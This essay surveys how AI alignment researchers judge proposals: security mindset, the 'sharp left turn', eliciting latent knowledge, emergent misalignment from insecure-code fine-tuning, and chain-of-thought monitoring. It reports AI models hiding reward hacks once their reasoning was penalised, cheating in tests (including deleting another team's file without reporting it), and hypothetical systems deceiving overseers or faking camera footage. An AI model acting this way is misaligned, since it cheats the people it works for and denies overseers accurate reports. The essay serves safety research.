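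Feelings of alarm need the same check. When one of Carlsmith's readers first heard the argument that AI could kill everyone, they found it easy to believe. They had assumed since childhood, long before they knew anything about AI, that humanity would die out before it could settle the galaxy. They would have felt this whether or not AI was dangerous, so the feeling is no better evidence than the view from Carlsmith's window.

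Feeling calm about an AI system may be weak evidence that it is safe, even after long experience with it. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so, researchers would feel about as calm after a year of working with it as after a year with a safe one. The likelihood ratio between the two cases would be close to 1, so researchers would need evidence about how the system works as well as how it behaves.

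## Judging alignment proposals by feel and by argument

If an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, an alignment proposal has to cover situations that nobody has observed yet, and covering most of them may not be enough. Being right 99 times out of 100 is excellent for a forecaster, but a lock that resists 99 of the 100 ways to pick it is useless against a burglar who knows the other one.

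A vague doubt can matter more for a proposal than for a forecast. Suppose relying on a plan that fails would be 100 times as bad as holding back, so a researcher should rely on a plan only if its chance of failure is below about 1%. The researcher puts that chance at 0.5%. A colleague then says that something about the plan feels wrong, though she can't say what. If she has this feeling about 90% of unsound plans and 30% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the chance of failure rises to about 1.5%. The researcher should now hold back. Lowering confidence in a forecast from 99.5% to 98.5% would rarely affect what anyone did.

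A researcher's doubt about an alignment proposal counts only if she is comfortable with most sound proposals. A proposal has to prevent the faults that people can't undo, but people can put up with others if they can notice and repair them.

### Looking for the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long urged AI researchers to adopt a "security mindset", a term from computer security. A programmer who worries about thieves might hide the file that holds users' passwords. Someone with a security mindset assumes that a thief will find the file, and stores only scrambled versions that are hard to turn back into passwords. This protects users even if nobody can guess how the thief will get in. Yudkowsky distrusts AI designs that resemble the hidden file, because they are safe only as long as a very capable system doesn't find a gap in them.

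Nate Soares judges plans by whether they address what he sees as the hardest part of the problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he writes that aiming an AGI at anything looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to human evolution, where natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control.

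In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares asked how more than a dozen approaches would survive the "sharp left turn". One was to train an AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was plotting anything. Soares compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He thought researchers had almost no idea how to keep an AI aimed at that goal after the turn, even though diamond is easy to define. Truth is much harder to define, so he concluded that the plan assumed a solution to the main problem.

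A researcher can use this method to reject a whole class of plans quickly. But Soares warned that he was not trying to give full arguments and had probably misunderstood some of the plans. He also invented most of the other side's lines in his dialogues and did not check them with most of the people concerned.

John Wentworth was investigating whether very different minds would form many of the same concepts, which might let people understand an AI's thinking. Soares expected this to fail but approved of it because success would solve a large part of the alignment problem. His sense of which part is hard therefore distinguishes between plans, which makes it more informative than general pessimism.

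His verdicts still depend heavily on whether the sharp left turn will happen. Suppose a bystander thinks the turn is 30% likely and expects a certain plan to fail 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it does not. The bystander would put the plan's overall chance of failure at 41%. Someone who is sure the turn will happen would put it at 90%, even if the two agree about every detail of the plan.

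### Asking for a story of failure

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also plans for the worst case, but he requires a specific objection before he rejects a proposal. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a training method once he can tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. The story can be unlikely, but it must not contradict anything he knows about the world.

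One method Christiano considered uses an AI that predicts what cameras will record if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans whose videos they will like. In his story of how this could fail, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage more appealing than any real outcome. Christiano thought this was far from certain to happen and might take a long time. But he could find no contradiction in the story, so he looked for a better method.

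Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to honestly report facts that are in its own model of the world but hidden from the people watching. ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. Its main example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI's model of the world may include the fact that the diamond is gone, while everyone watching thinks it is safe.

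An obvious approach is to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, and to reward it when people can confirm its answers. But an honest reporter, which reports what the AI knows, would earn the same reward as an imitator, which works out what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't tell which answer to reward.

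One proposal is to reward the reporter for using less computation, in the hope that looking up what the AI already knows takes less work than imitating a person. ARC's counterexample is an AI whose picture of the world is so complex and alien that translating it into human terms takes more work than predicting what a person would say. The reward would then favour a reporter that imitates a person.

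Someone could try to repair the proposal by training on questions so hard that honesty is always the easiest strategy. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that no existing proposal could guarantee this. He adds that if the reporter has to spend most of its time searching for a way to answer, it can save time by settling for a procedure that is easy to find, even if that procedure is slow to run. Rewarding speed would then do little to encourage honesty.

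Because each objection is specific, other people can look for mistakes in it, and Christiano sometimes finds them himself. He once rejected a method because of a story in which an AI predicted everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. He then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible in that much detail. This resolved the objection only briefly, because the AI could instead use a less detailed model that was still unfamiliar to people, which brought back the original difficulty.

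Soares also objected to eliciting latent knowledge, and one of his objections is close to ARC's counterexample. He compared the reporter to a brain scanner that researchers use on animals throughout evolution. The scanner works well until one species invents language and abstract mathematics, when the researchers can no longer interpret what they see. He also argued that a reporter able to keep up with a superhuman AI might be so capable that it would need to be aligned too. He took these problems as signs that the plan avoided the hard part, while ARC treated similar problems as reasons to change the method and try again.

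Christiano's approach can miss a flaw that nobody can describe. He didn't expect a proof of safety, and thought the best case would be some convincing arguments plus years of failed attempts to find a plausible story of how the proposal fails. Those failed attempts would be good evidence only if the people searching were good at finding real flaws. Soares's approach might catch a flaw that nobody can describe, but others can't easily tell when it has rejected a sound plan.

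### Confidence and argument

Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He agreed with much of the list. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that no current plan was especially likely to work without a lot of changes. But he objected that Yudkowsky made "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

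Yudkowsky's institute had tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano thought the failure was weak evidence that corrigibility was unworkable, because so few people had worked on the problem and the institute would also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

He also objected that Yudkowsky moved too easily from finding a flaw in one version of a method to doubting every version. A critic who says that a line of research can't succeed has to consider all the details that future researchers might choose. Yudkowsky readily grants the same freedom to choose details to a hostile AI, which needs only one way to cause trouble. Researchers also need only one method that works, although they have to find it in time and recognise it.

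It seemed to Christiano that much of Yudkowsky's confidence came from intuitions that Yudkowsky felt twenty years of events had supported. If events had supported them, Christiano argued, people with those intuitions should predict events better than people without them, and he offered to make competing forecasts. He compared the disagreement to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Both may have good intuitions from proving similar theorems, but they should settle the matter with a proof.

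Christiano also relied on intuition when he guessed a 25 to 50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He admitted that the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He thought such intuitions could justify 50%, but that it would be crazy to be confident because of them.

Christiano had described Yudkowsky as fairly confident that nobody could train powerful systems by imitating human thoughts. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people definitely could, but that with enough training they would get an AI that pursued its own goal and worked out how to imitate people. According to another comment, what mattered was whether this would happen before or after such systems became superhuman, and existing language models did not seem to work that way.

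A few weeks later, Soares answered the demand for forecasts in a post. Some people had told him that if he was right, they would find out when language models proved strangely hard to teach about ethics. He said he had never expected this and did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had.

Soares's position is consistent, since a theory about what happens after a sudden change can be true even if nothing beforehand points to it. But it does not support great confidence. If the theory and its rivals predict the same events until the change, those events can't be evidence for or against it. Nobody has had the feedback on superhuman AI that would train an intuition, so the case for near-certainty has to rest on explicit arguments, and Soares said he was not giving his in full.

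Christiano was therefore right about confidence, but this doesn't make any plan safe enough to use. Someone who lowers their estimate of a plan's chance of failure from 99% to 50% still shouldn't rely on it for a system that could kill everyone.

### A result that few people predicted

Experiments on existing models can show whose expectations are accurate, at least for those models. One surprising result came in early 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. Each example answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

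The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

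Researchers discovered emergent misalignment almost by accident. *On emergent misalignment* reports that they had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it gave itself a low score, so they checked whether it was misaligned.

Betley and colleagues then compared the model trained on insecure code with other models to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. But training on number sequences that often included 666 and 911 did produce some misaligned answers. They think the apparent intention behind the training examples matters, as well as their content.

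Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Most found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted these results. He called the survey "little", so it is limited evidence about the whole field, but it is much better evidence than the many claims afterwards that the result was obvious.

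One person had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but was still surprised when a model trained to write bad code praised Hitler. A similar vague doubt might have led someone to test a plan more widely before relying on it, but it could not have led them to expect this particular result.

Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome either, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then. He reasoned that if bad code and hostility to humans go together inside a model, good code and kindness may too, and people might get more useful work from AI before it turns on them. He still expected sufficiently advanced AI to do so eventually. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, interpreted the survey more gloomily, as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

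Both reactions are reasonable, because the experiment supports a claim about how the effects of training spread, and that spread can help or harm. The result gives little support to either side's view of superhuman AI, since neither side had predicted it.

Later work suggests that measurements may do better than intuition here. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so a forecast could get the overall rate right and still miss the behaviour that would make a plan fail.

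### Penalising what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to look for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Penalising a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut might seem a sensible next step.

Google did this by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally affecting a model's written reasoning in one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

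| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks it did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If hacks increased at the same rate as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

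The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. But in a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

Yudkowsky warned in his 2022 list that if developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they get partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experimental example in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide those plans and continued to cheat.

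This was a good prediction, and it came from a short explicit argument. Once Yudkowsky had pointed out the danger, anyone could check the argument without special intuition. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and if shortcuts still earn a high score, training will favour taking them without mentioning them.

Christiano had cited training with interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model, as a case where Yudkowsky objected to one version of a project and gave up on the rest too easily. Google's result supports both. Penalising written reasoning went wrong as Yudkowsky's argument implied, but developers can read the reasoning without penalising it, which is Google's policy. The result is evidence against penalising the reasoning, but only weak evidence that the reasoning is useless to developers.

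### Plans that worked better than critics expected

People also underestimate what will work. In 2022 Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expected systems that could speed up research by suggesting ideas, finding problems and proposing changes. METR's tentative finding that AI has sped up model development at Anthropic supports him on this point, but it doesn't show that AI speeds up alignment research as much. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can check some of that research through experiments or formal methods, but that conceptual work is harder to evaluate.

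Efforts to stop reward hacking have also gone better at some companies than a pessimist might have expected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests in which the AI safety firm Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios where it could cheat. In one, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

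Someone who felt that training by reward would inevitably make capable models cheat in most such tests should lower their confidence. The comparison does not show which company's methods caused the difference, because the models differ in many ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that small-scale cheating is a bad sign for more serious work. It is less certain that the absence of cheating is a good sign, because a model that never cheats in a test might still cheat when it has more to gain or can tell that nobody is checking.

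### Making a doubt testable

Suppose a company plans to use a second AI model, a monitor, to read its agent's written reasoning and report any shortcuts. The company will never penalise the reasoning itself. A critic says, "This will not work." The critic and a supporter of the plan could turn that into a testable claim in four steps:

1. **Find the step that fails.** The critic explains that more capable agents will take shortcuts without writing about them, so the monitor will have nothing to report.
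2. **Choose something to count.** Researchers give the agent hundreds of programming tasks with a deliberate loophole. They identify shortcuts from the finished code, so the count doesn't depend on what the agent writes, and then work out what share of shortcuts it left unmentioned.
3. **Write down probabilities.** For the company's next agent, the critic gives a 70% chance that this share will be above 25%. The supporter gives 10%.
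4. **Agree on what will follow.** If the share is above 25%, the company will not rely on the monitor alone.

If the share is above 25%, the result favours the critic by seven to one, and a bystander who had trusted the critic and the supporter equally should have 87.5% credence in the critic's account. If the share is lower, the result favours the supporter by three to one, and that credence should be 25%. The researchers need enough shortcuts to tell these results apart. With 200 shortcuts, a measured share of 30% could easily be off by six percentage points, so the true share could be below 25%.

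The critic may say that the monitor will work for the next agent but fail for a superhuman one. The supporter should then ask what the earliest sign of that failure would be. One possible sign is a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning when asked, since a model that does this well could leave out whatever the monitor is looking for. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it at the time of release because the test for it did not yet exist.

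If the critic can't name any early sign, no experiment on current models will settle the dispute. The critic can still describe how a superhuman agent would get past the monitor, and the supporter can look for a contradiction in that story or change the plan. If they can't find a contradiction or fix the plan, the company should not rely on the monitor for a superhuman agent, even if it has worked perfectly on every agent so far.
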